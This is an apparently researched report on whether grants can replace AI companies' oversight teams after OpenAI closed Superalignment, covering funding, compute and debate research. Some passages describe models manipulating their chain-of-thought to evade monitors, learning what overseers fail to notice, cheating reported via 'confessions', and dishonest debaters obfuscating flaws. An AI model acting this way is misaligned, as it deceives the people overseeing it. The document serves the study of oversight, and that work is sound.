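The reasons Leike gave for leaving OpenAI in May 2024 were about its priorities, not its grants. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about "core priorities for quite some time", that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

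*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives more detail about the shortage, based on accounts from half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request more between budget meetings. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests, although it had received nothing close to the 20% OpenAI publicly promised. One source said the lack of computing power blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for more, and he stopped working at OpenAI after taking part in the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023.

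Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Most said it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, but one said the team had been short from the start. Nobody told the team whether the promised 20% meant 20% every year for four years or 5% a year. According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

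The argument against relying on grants follows from this account. If only a co-founder of OpenAI could win computing power for a team inside the company, a professor with a grant has little chance. The professor doesn't attend the budget meetings and, even with twice the grant, can't change how the company trains its next model or delay a release. But this is an inference from what Leike and the anonymous sources said about the company. Leike had helped launch the Fast Grants five months before he left, so he evidently thought outside research was worth paying for.

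Kahn's reporting also weakens the argument in one respect, because Superalignment's members worked inside OpenAI and still could not get the computing power they needed. If the team received only 1% or 2%, OpenAI gave up less by dissolving it than the original promise suggests, and outsiders have less to replace.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) criticised OpenAI's outside funding more directly. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship pays outsiders to do safety research but gives them no access to OpenAI's internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). The Next Web objected that the programme puts safety research "at arm's length from the company, rather than restoring internal safety infrastructure". It left open whether such a fellowship could meaningfully replace in-house research.

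The Next Web also pointed out that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after the New Yorker had reported on the dissolution of its safety teams. OpenAI had already found workspace for the fellows in Berkeley, so it must have planned the programme earlier, though it may have timed the announcement as a response. The Next Web's list of closures includes the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in early 2026, and describes it as Superalignment's successor. But according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, that team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Its closure is therefore weak evidence about oversight research.

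Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on how to make future models safe. OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining members within the company, where they could have continued some of their research. But tests of current models only partly replace research on supervising future ones.

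### The work is better done outside companies

Yoshua Bengio drew a different lesson from the end of Superalignment. The Next Web implied that OpenAI should rebuild its internal safety work, whereas Bengio launched a new organisation, LawZero, in 2025. He then told the Financial Times that he doubted whether commercial developers such as OpenAI would stay true to their original missions. The Decoder reports that he also mentioned the disbanded team. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says that he wanted "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives". LawZero is a nonprofit so that it will be "insulated from market and government pressures".

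The main worry is a conflict of interest. A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to conclude that its supervision of the model works. The founders of Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, therefore wrote that companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety". A grantmaker similarly argues in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that competitive pressure may lead companies to downplay catastrophic risks or overestimate their ability to reduce them. Outside researchers may also feel freer than employees to disagree with a company's prevailing opinion.

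The same grantmaker says that companies favour safety research that suits their strengths, such as scalable oversight with current large models. A funder who accepted this argument would leave that research to the companies and pay for something else. If a company then closed its oversight team, the funder's grants would not make up for the lost work unless the funder noticed and changed what they funded. So someone can think outside research is extremely valuable without expecting it to replace what a company has cut.

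Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them access to models, good security and a view of training as it happens. They stayed out partly because "We might need to yell". If they find only obstacles to alignment, they can say so more loudly from outside. Irving later told 80,000 Hours that he had put this badly, because they intend to publish obstacles throughout their work rather than save them for one big alarm. The founders also believe that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that anyone who joined to do something else would soon feel pressure to work on more urgent problems.

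This matters for scalable oversight because Irving believes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely on some version of it. A proof that a popular method fails once models surpass their supervisors would be a great success for a theorist but bad news for a company that used the method. Irving, however, thinks the companies do so little theory because experiments have worked well for them for so long that they find it hard to imagine needing anything else, so commercial pressure may not be the reason. A company could overcome that habit by hiring theorists, which Irving thinks the companies should do.

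He also thinks that many safety researchers at AI companies would do more good in a government or a nonprofit, because the companies already have so many that each additional one contributes less. But he said it would probably be bad if all of them left. Working outside the companies also has drawbacks. Resolution's founders expect that companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with groups that lack strong security, or may not be free to share them at all. Nonprofit status also doesn't completely separate researchers from company money. LawZero's grant from UK AISI, for instance, comes from a fund that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft support.

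Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that Miles Brundage had founded a nonprofit, AVERI, to advocate independent audits of the leading AI companies. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies and should, over time, exist outside them too. These are good reasons to want outsiders to check the companies' work, but they don't show who should invent new oversight methods. An AI company with a large oversight team might still need an independent auditor, just as a business with excellent accountants does.

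### Where the views disagree

The four views lead to different expectations on five points: the size of the grant-funded and company efforts, what researchers can study without frontier models, what work requires inside access, whether results reach the companies, and whether grants last. People who hold these views have made few explicit predictions, so most of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

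| Point in dispute | Outsiders can do much of the work | Grants complement company teams | Grants cannot make up for lost teams | The work is better done outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the two efforts | Outside research can grow well beyond a single company team, because many groups can share the problems | Companies keep substantial teams while grants grow | Companies cut more than grants add, especially in computing power | Independent groups can grow large enough to pursue what companies neglect |
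| Research without frontier models | Theory and small experiments produce many of the important results | Outsiders produce useful new ideas, mainly in conceptual and exploratory work | Outsiders make progress but leave the hardest practical questions open | Outsiders find important results that companies had little reason to look for |
| Work that needs inside access | Only a limited part of the field needs it | A distinct group of projects needs it, and company staff do them | Many crucial projects need it, and grantees rarely get it | Some projects need it, but the freedom to disagree is worth the loss |
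| Whether results reach companies | Companies adopt good methods that outsiders publish | Company researchers test and adapt outside results | Companies use few outside results once the people who would have championed them leave | Results can also influence governments and the public, so adoption is not the only test |
| Whether grants last | Short grants can achieve a lot, because many problems are separable | Companies keep contributing because they benefit from outside ideas | Funders can withdraw grants as easily as companies can close teams | Researchers need lasting support from funders with no stake in the companies |

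OpenAI and its critics agree that some important research depends on frontier models and is hard for outsiders to do. They disagree mainly about whether OpenAI still does enough of that research itself. Evidence about the company's staff and computing power is therefore more relevant to their dispute than another successful experiment on a small model.

Evidence about whether companies adopt outside research matters more to some views than to others. If no company ever used a new debate protocol, that would badly damage UK AISI's hopes for outside theorists. A proof that debate fails might still count as a success for Resolution, even if every company ignored it, because it could persuade a government to slow AI development.

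## Whether company teams shrank and how the outside money compares

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024 but continued doing oversight research. In mid-2026 it was hiring for a team called Alignment Oversight, and about 200 of its staff worked on safety of some kind. It seems to have given up having a group with a four-year horizon and a promise of large amounts of computing power. Outside funders have since provided enough money for many more people than that group had, but individual grantees probably have far less computing power than OpenAI promised its team.

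### OpenAI's pledge and the end of Superalignment

In *Introducing Superalignment*, its July 2023 announcement of the team, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for the problem of aligning superintelligence. The amount was fixed at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

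OpenAI also promised the computing power for work on the problem as a whole, without reserving it for the team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. On a generous reading, it could therefore have kept its promise while giving the team much less than 20%. The people who told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% were describing the team's own allocation. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment, so it did not offer this defence. Kahn's sources named Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, as the executive who told the team that OpenAI had turned down its requests for more computing power. They said Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

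Scalable oversight was part of the team's plan from the start. OpenAI wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do most of the work. To train this system, the team would use AI to help evaluate other AI and study how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot. To check the result, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. Because the plan included work other than oversight, only some of the team can have been working on oversight at any one time.

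Leike resigned two days after Sutskever's departure, and OpenAI then told the rest of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. Goldman and Kahn cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would merge the team into its broader research efforts. The Superalignment team had lasted ten months of the pledge's four years. According to Kahn, OpenAI had also lost at least six other safety researchers from various teams in the preceding months.

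### The later closures were not of oversight teams

OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage said OpenAI would reassign the members to other teams, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW, a local television station. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI at the time, testified in 2026 that staff of the closed teams could look for other jobs inside the company, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. She saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. Brundage went on to do policy research outside the industry on how companies and governments should prepare for advanced AI. The closure may have been a loss, but it took little away from research on how to supervise models.

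OpenAI's Mission Alignment team promoted the company's mission, though its name makes it easy to mistake for an oversight team. Altman announced the team in September 2024. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams. Platformer reported that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist".

Some press coverage confused Mission Alignment with a different group. The news story *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) describes Achiam as the former head of OpenAI's "Alignment team" and quotes a job posting for that team about making AI follow human intent in adversarial or high-stakes situations. But OpenAI was still recruiting for its alignment teams months after Mission Alignment closed, so they cannot have been the same. The Next Web may have made a similar mistake when it called Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment.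 Counting all three closures as cuts to oversight research therefore overstates the loss, because only Superalignment's closure clearly was one.

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff again in the summer of 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Stan counted the reorganisation as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Oversight researchers might benefit from having one executive responsible for both their methods and the models. They might also lose out when their work competes with the models for chips, as Kahn's sources said had happened to Superalignment.

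In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had described much the same division of responsibility, so the dispute is mostly about whether a team still exists when each of its subjects has a separate leader. Either way, Preparedness measured how dangerous models were, which can show that better supervision is urgent but does not provide that supervision.

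### What OpenAI does now

*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a report from the 2026 court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, gives the best available number for OpenAI's safety staff. The figure comes from Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board. It is eight times the size of Superalignment, but it covers much more than alignment research. Kolter included people who build guardrails, run evaluations, write the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave) and carry out investigations. He also said that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do, but he did not say how much.

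OpenAI's job advertisements are more informative about oversight. *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes a team that studies how people can supervise, constrain and correct increasingly intelligent systems, and that also builds oversight tools for current use. The team's recent work includes code review and action monitoring for Codex, the company's coding agent. In action monitoring, a second system watches what an agent does so that someone can step in. Code review by AI is a smaller version of the problem in OpenAI's earlier example of the million lines of code.

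The same team also uses records of human interventions to train later models. A model trained on its overseer's objections might behave better, but it might also learn what the overseer fails to notice. OpenAI wants the team to find ways to use this data while keeping the overseer effective and independent.

A second team works on honesty. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science*, the team has trained models to make "confessions", in which a model gives its answer and then reports what was wrong with it, including any cheating. If the confessions are truthful, human supervisors have fewer problems to find on their own. In both advertisements, OpenAI asks for experience in scalable oversight or related fields and promises to publish some of the work. The advertisements show that OpenAI wants this work done, but not how many people do it or how well.

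In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the company's main bet for checking its alignment methods has been chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI tries to reward only the outcome of that reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its reasoning, where a monitor can look for it.

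Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down. This is a standard scalable oversight problem, in which a method of supervision gets weaker as models get stronger. Pachocki hopes to improve the method by training monitors that can also examine the model's internals. He still believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

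OpenAI's current plans have much in common with Superalignment. Pachocki's first priority for OpenAI is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on the alignment problem, which closely resembles the 2023 plan. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, describes tests on fixed sets of problems, monitoring during training and use, and audits by people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The 2023 plan included similar stress tests.

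Some kinds of research now get less attention. Neither advertisement mentions debate or weak-to-strong generalization. The Alignment Oversight team typically plans research over three to six months, while OpenAI announced Superalignment as a four-year bet. Pachocki also thinks OpenAI is unlikely to find a satisfactory theory of how models generalise soon without help from more powerful AI, and he gives testing priority for now. This fits what Altman and Brockman said in 2024 about tight feedback loops. If OpenAI has left a gap, it is probably in slower, more theoretical work, which UK AISI also emphasised in its list of research questions.

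### Where the researchers went

The most prominent people who left Superalignment and OpenAI's other teams mostly stayed in the field. Leike became head of alignment at Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who worked on AI safety, also joined Anthropic, Futurism reported. Brundage and Irving later helped found nonprofits.

People also move from outside organizations to companies. Paul Christiano led alignment at OpenAI, and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He recently joined OpenAI's board, according to Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He helped propose debate and task decomposition, so OpenAI now has a director who knows oversight research very well, although board members do not run experiments. Joe Carlsmith worked on AI strategy at Coefficient Giving, a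 funder, before he moved to Anthropic, where he was working by the time of Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*.

These people are well known and their moves make the news, but the other members of a 25-person team are harder to follow. Some may have continued their research at OpenAI, and others may have moved to products. Still, when a senior researcher goes from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI loses more than the field does. Anthropic's 2026 experiments with AI agents that do weak-to-strong research continue work that Burns and colleagues began at OpenAI. Another company did what one might have hoped grants would do, and it could also try a method on its own production model.

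We would need dated headcounts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well, and a definition of oversight that applied equally to all three companies, to tell whether company oversight research grew or shrank overall. Irving thinks the companies already have plenty of safety researchers, which suggests growth, but this is only an informed impression. If he is also right that all three rely on some form of scalable oversight, they have a commercial reason to keep working on it.

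Government pressure may lead companies to form more safety teams, at least on paper. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Even if every company met the deadline, the new teams would be a poor measure of oversight research, because an internal safety team could spend all its time on security reviews or product testing.

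### How many researchers the grants could pay for

A grant budget can be compared with a team in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one person's full-time work for a year. OpenAI's Fast Grants offered graduate students $150,000 for a year, so at that rate the programme's $10 million could have paid for about 67 researcher-years. Superalignment had about 25 people for ten months, or about 21 researcher-years, and fewer if it took time to hire them. At that size, it would have had 100 researcher-years over the full four years.

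At this price, the Fast Grants could have paid for three times as much research labour as Superalignment ever provided, and two-thirds of what it would have provided if OpenAI had kept it going. However, $150,000 is the cost of a student. A postdoc or an engineer usually costs more once a university adds benefits and overheads, and OpenAI pays more still. In 2026, both of its alignment teams advertised salaries of $250,000 to $445,000 plus equity.

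The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed cost. The $250,000 figure is an assumed cost for an experienced researcher at a university or nonprofit, including some computing. The $350,000 figure is roughly the middle of OpenAI's salary range and excludes equity and computing.

| Assumed cost of a researcher-year | Fast Grants, $10M | As years of a 25-person team | Alignment Project, £27M ($36M) | As years of a 25-person team |
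|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 67 | 2.7 | 240 | 9.6 |
| $250,000 | 40 | 1.6 | 144 | 5.8 |
| $350,000 | 29 | 1.1 | 103 | 4.1 |

Even at company salaries, then, the Fast Grants would have paid a team the size of Superalignment for about a year, and the Alignment Project's fund would have paid it for about four. The true cost to a company is higher. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at big AI companies. At $1 million each, $10 million would pay ten people for a year.

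The table also counts both funds in full, although only part of each went to scalable oversight. If the Fast Grants had the same share of such work as Open Philanthropy's deep-learning call, where seven of the 23 named recipients were in the closest category, about 20 of the 67 researcher-years went to something like oversight. Comparing those 20 with all of Superalignment's 21 would be unfair, because the team also worked on interpretability and adversarial testing. The Fast Grants followed the team's agenda fairly closely, so it is reasonable to compare the whole programme with the whole team. The Alignment Project also funded economics and the theory of optimisers, so a larger share of its total should be excluded.

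Equal researcher-years don't mean equal progress either. A student in the first year of a new field will spend much of it learning, while two of the world's best-known researchers led Superalignment. Fifty grantees at different universities also can't easily divide up one large experiment. But they are less likely to share blind spots, and a student who finishes a fellowship may have a long career in oversight research ahead.

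AI agents make the comparison harder still. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the summer of 2026. At that ratio, a 25-person team would work alongside the equivalent of about 78 agents. An agent's workday may be worth much more or much less than a person's, depending on the task, but headcounts from 2024 and 2026 no longer measure the same capacity.

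### How the computing power compares

Half of each Fast Grants fellowship, $75,000, was for computing and other research costs. OpenAI did not give a dollar value for its 20% pledge when it made it, so the two can't be compared directly. But it is still possible to calculate how large the pledge would have to be for each Superalignment researcher to get the same amount as a student.

Let V be the value of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A fifth of V, spread evenly over four years and shared among 25 people, gives each of them:

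0.20 × V / (4 × 25) = 0.002 × V per year

Each team member's yearly share would equal one $75,000 student budget if V were $37.5 million. OpenAI was already running one of the world's most popular AI services and training frontier models, so V must have been far higher. If V was, for illustration, $1 billion, each member's share would have been $2 million a year, or about 27 student budgets, and the whole pledge would have been worth $200 million, 20 times the Fast Grants programme. If V was $5 billion, these amounts would be five times as large.

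That is what OpenAI pledged, but the team did not get it. If the 1% to 2% that The New Yorker reported had the same base and also covered four years, then at V = $1 billion each person had $100,000 to $200,000 a year in computing power. This is more than a student's budget, but not vastly more. On these assumptions, the Fast Grants came much closer to replacing the computing power that Superalignment received than the computing power that OpenAI had promised.

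The gap between a student and a company researcher has probably grown since then. According to Constantin, by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges API customers, and those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Inference means running a finished model, in this case mostly to run coding agents. A budget of $75,000 would last 125 days at the median rate and 11 days at the higher one. Over 250 working days, the median researcher's use would cost $150,000, as much as the whole fellowship, including the stipend.

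OpenAI presumably spends much less to run its models than its customers pay, so these prices overstate its costs, though not those of a student, who has to pay them. The figures also leave out training, which accounts for much of the computing in weak-to-strong experiments and in experiments that train debaters.

A student with $75,000 could still buy about 3,400 agent-hours at the $22 an hour that agents cost in the *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* project. The budget is a more serious limit for someone who needs to train large models many times, but it may be more than enough for a theorist trying to prove something about debate.

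### How fast outside funding has grown

The Fast Grants and the Alignment Project are small compared with the growth of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants. Jake Mendel, one of its grantmakers, wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that the technical team had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. According to the final figures in Coefficient Giving's letter, which are slightly higher, the total more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

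The $111 million increase alone would pay for 740 researcher-years at the student price or about 317 at OpenAI's mid-range salary. Employing 25 oversight researchers for a year at that salary would cost $8.75 million, or about 8% of the increase. If critics mainly have Superalignment in mind, they would therefore struggle to argue that companies have cut more researchers than grants have added, though they have a better case on computing power.

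But Coefficient Giving's letter gives two reasons for the increase, and neither is the closure of Superalignment. More capable AI had made experimental safety work easier, and the field's main shortage had shifted from useful research directions to money and talent. The funder would probably have expanded even if OpenAI had kept its team. In that case the field would have had both, so the grants have added to the total without replacing anything in particular.

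Very little of this money is labelled as funding for scalable oversight. Transformer counted $12 million for alignment and oversight projects in 2024, about a quarter of the $46 million that the funder later reported for all its technical safety grants that year. The $12 million includes alignment projects that had nothing to do with oversight. If the share stayed the same, alignment and oversight projects together would have received about $41 million in 2025, but the share may well have fallen, since oversight was less visible in the 2025 call. Transformer and the funder may also have defined their categories differently, so the fraction is only a rough guide.

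Governments have also become significant funders. The Alignment Project began with £15 million, which Transformer compared to the £59 million ($79 million) that ARIA, a UK government research agency, had committed a year earlier to a project called Safeguarded AI. ARIA also belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition. Adding these programmes together would count some money twice and mix annual spending with multi-year funds.

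Forecasts for 2026 are mixed. Coefficient Giving's letter says that nearly every one of its funds has a larger budget, but that its AI giving may not increase dramatically in 2026 because some of its teams will be helping to create organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028. Mendel also wanted to expand in 2026, although a shortage of grantmakers was already holding the team back. Rougher estimates that cover every kind of AI safety, including policy and training programmes, put Coefficient Giving at about $1 billion for 2026 and the main funders together at over $1.5 billion. Those estimates rely partly on plans and half-year totals, and they include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Most of that $250 million is unlikely to go to oversight research, because the foundation's interests in this area extend to biosecurity, cybersecurity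 and the effects of AI on young people.

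## What outside researchers have found without frontier model access

Outside researchers have made their most reliable progress in debate theory, which requires no model, and they have good evidence that debate can help human judges. Experiments with small and open-weight models have produced some striking results, but it is hard to know which would hold for stronger models. In relevant tests at AI companies, Google DeepMind found a modest benefit from training a larger model with debate, while Anthropic found no clear benefit from a weak-to-strong method that had worked well on small models.

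### How debate narrows down a long argument

Debaters can narrow a dispute about a computer program in much the same way as one about counting prime numbers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a program. A second system reviews the change and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing each step. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library (a package of ready-made code), and says the library doesn't work that way. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

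*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work as the smallest number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. It concludes that very little inspection is enough even for complex tasks, which would reduce the time needed from human judges.

However, the honest debater has to be able to find the faulty step, and the obfuscated arguments problem arises when neither debater knows where it is. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't produce the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which.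 The honest debater has to choose one to challenge and will probably choose a true one, so the judge will rule for the dishonest debater.

An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoided this problem by making debaters write out their whole argument in steps a person could judge. In the code example, the first system would have to document why every piece of the program works. This gives up debate's main advantage, which is that nobody has to spell out the parts that aren't in dispute.

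### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the narrowing down but gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover makes an argument, and the estimator only has to say how likely each part of it is to be true. A debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
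3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the main claim from the one the estimator gave earlier, the prover gains by having predicted the direction of the error and loses by having predicted the opposite.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and the size of the prover's reward depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that verdict.

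In the earlier example of an argument with ten subclaims, one is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one, so the estimator is wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the estimator's error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding flaws, and the estimator can win without finding them.

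The disadvantage is that an honest prover can now lose. An estimator could cast a little doubt on every step of a correct argument, and if the argument needs all its steps, those small doubts add up to a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. Suppose that each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

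A small ρ means that no small set of subclaims can overturn the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, reversing the majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A ten-step mathematical proof that fails if any one step fails is much less stable, with a ρ of 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that under this protocol, an honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it can expect a positive reward against any estimator. They also proved that if the prover is dishonest, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low without much more computation than the prover uses, even when the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, but it doesn't reward a prover for obfuscation.

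Stability also reduces the number of attempts needed in training. If an opponent can only challenge subclaims at random, it would need about 5⁶, or 15,625, attempts to catch a single hidden flaw in a debate with five subclaims in each of six rounds. In prover-estimator debate, the number grows with ρ instead, so if ρ is 2, it is roughly 2⁶, or 64, times a constant.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists, but not that training would produce one. They construct it using a procedure that consults the true answers, which they note nobody could run in practice. The computation required in the proof also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so ten subclaims in a round would multiply it by about a billion. A practical version would need fewer subclaims or a way to estimate that takes less computation.

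The result would carry over to stronger models only if training found these strategies, important questions had stable arguments, and people judged the final claims correctly. The researchers suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument, which are often unstable, and using debate for the rest. They leave open how to handle systematic human errors, or debaters who hide information in their choice of subclaims.

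Other theorists have raised related concerns. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that scalable oversight research should centre on learning, because a debate's ability to certify a model's answers does not show that a judge could supervise that model. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which had Australian government funding, shows that two honest debaters could still use a transcript to disclose information they should not. Nobody needed a frontier model to find these problems, and it is much better to find them before a company relies on debate than afterwards.

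The theorem's history also shows what grants can do. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving, then at the UK government's AISI, had the original idea and wrote the first version of the paper, but its main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three university researchers, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error without access to any company's systems, and became co-authors of the corrected version in July 2026. Li was working on a Coefficient Giving grant held by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and a US National Science Foundation institute supported Xun.

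### Debate with human judges

In the first experiments with human debates, in 2022, Alicia Parrish, Samuel Bowman and others found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tried again at New York University with longer debates and more skilled debaters. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of the university's debate team.

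Two debaters read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters of it per turn, and the software marked the quotes as genuine. In an average debate, together they could reveal at most about 1.8% of the story per round.

The judge decided when to stop, and received a score based on accuracy and speed:

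score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and finished at 80% would score −0.42, where zero is a perfect score. Another round was then worthwhile only if the judge expected it to raise the 80% to about 83%. Without the penalty for continuing, a judge could have waited until the debaters had quoted most of the story.

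Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is a worst case of ordinary human feedback, where the rater hears only from the system being rated. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates several months before they developed the consultancy baseline.

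In 46% of the judges' errors in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of their errors in consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expected debate to work better with more skilled debaters, and consultancy to work worse with more skilled consultants. When they tested GPT-4 as the debater, they found no difference between the two methods, but they thought GPT-4 might not be good enough at arguing yet.

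In early 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that AI debaters could help judges answer questions more accurately. They used GPT-4-Turbo and improved its debating by choosing the best of 16 versions of each argument. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who had neither the source text nor any help. AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48% without either.

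In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael then trained debaters instead of only prompting them. They fine-tuned an open-weight Llama model to win debates about the same kind of stories, using a separate AI judge that they had trained to report well-calibrated probabilities. Calibration mattered because an AI judge in earlier work had believed consultants about 90% of the time. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reported that making the debaters stronger significantly improved the judge's accuracy only under debate. This result matched the prediction from the human experiments, as had an earlier result with a better commercial model.

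In all of these successful experiments, though, the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, so debate may have helped mainly by supplying the missing evidence. Supervising a superhuman system will often be different. The supervisor may have all the evidence and still not understand it, and there may be no software to verify quotes. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. AI judges did not consistently do better with these debates than when they answered directly.

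#### A larger test in 2026

The 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested people without using a hidden text. María Victoria Carro and her colleagues, most of them in Argentina, recruited 507 people online for five experiments about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Some of them then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model than the GPT-4 used in the 2023 debates.

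Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Encouragingly, debate still helped when the debaters were much more capable. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The debate group also started well below 50%, so part of its gain may have been a return towards chance.

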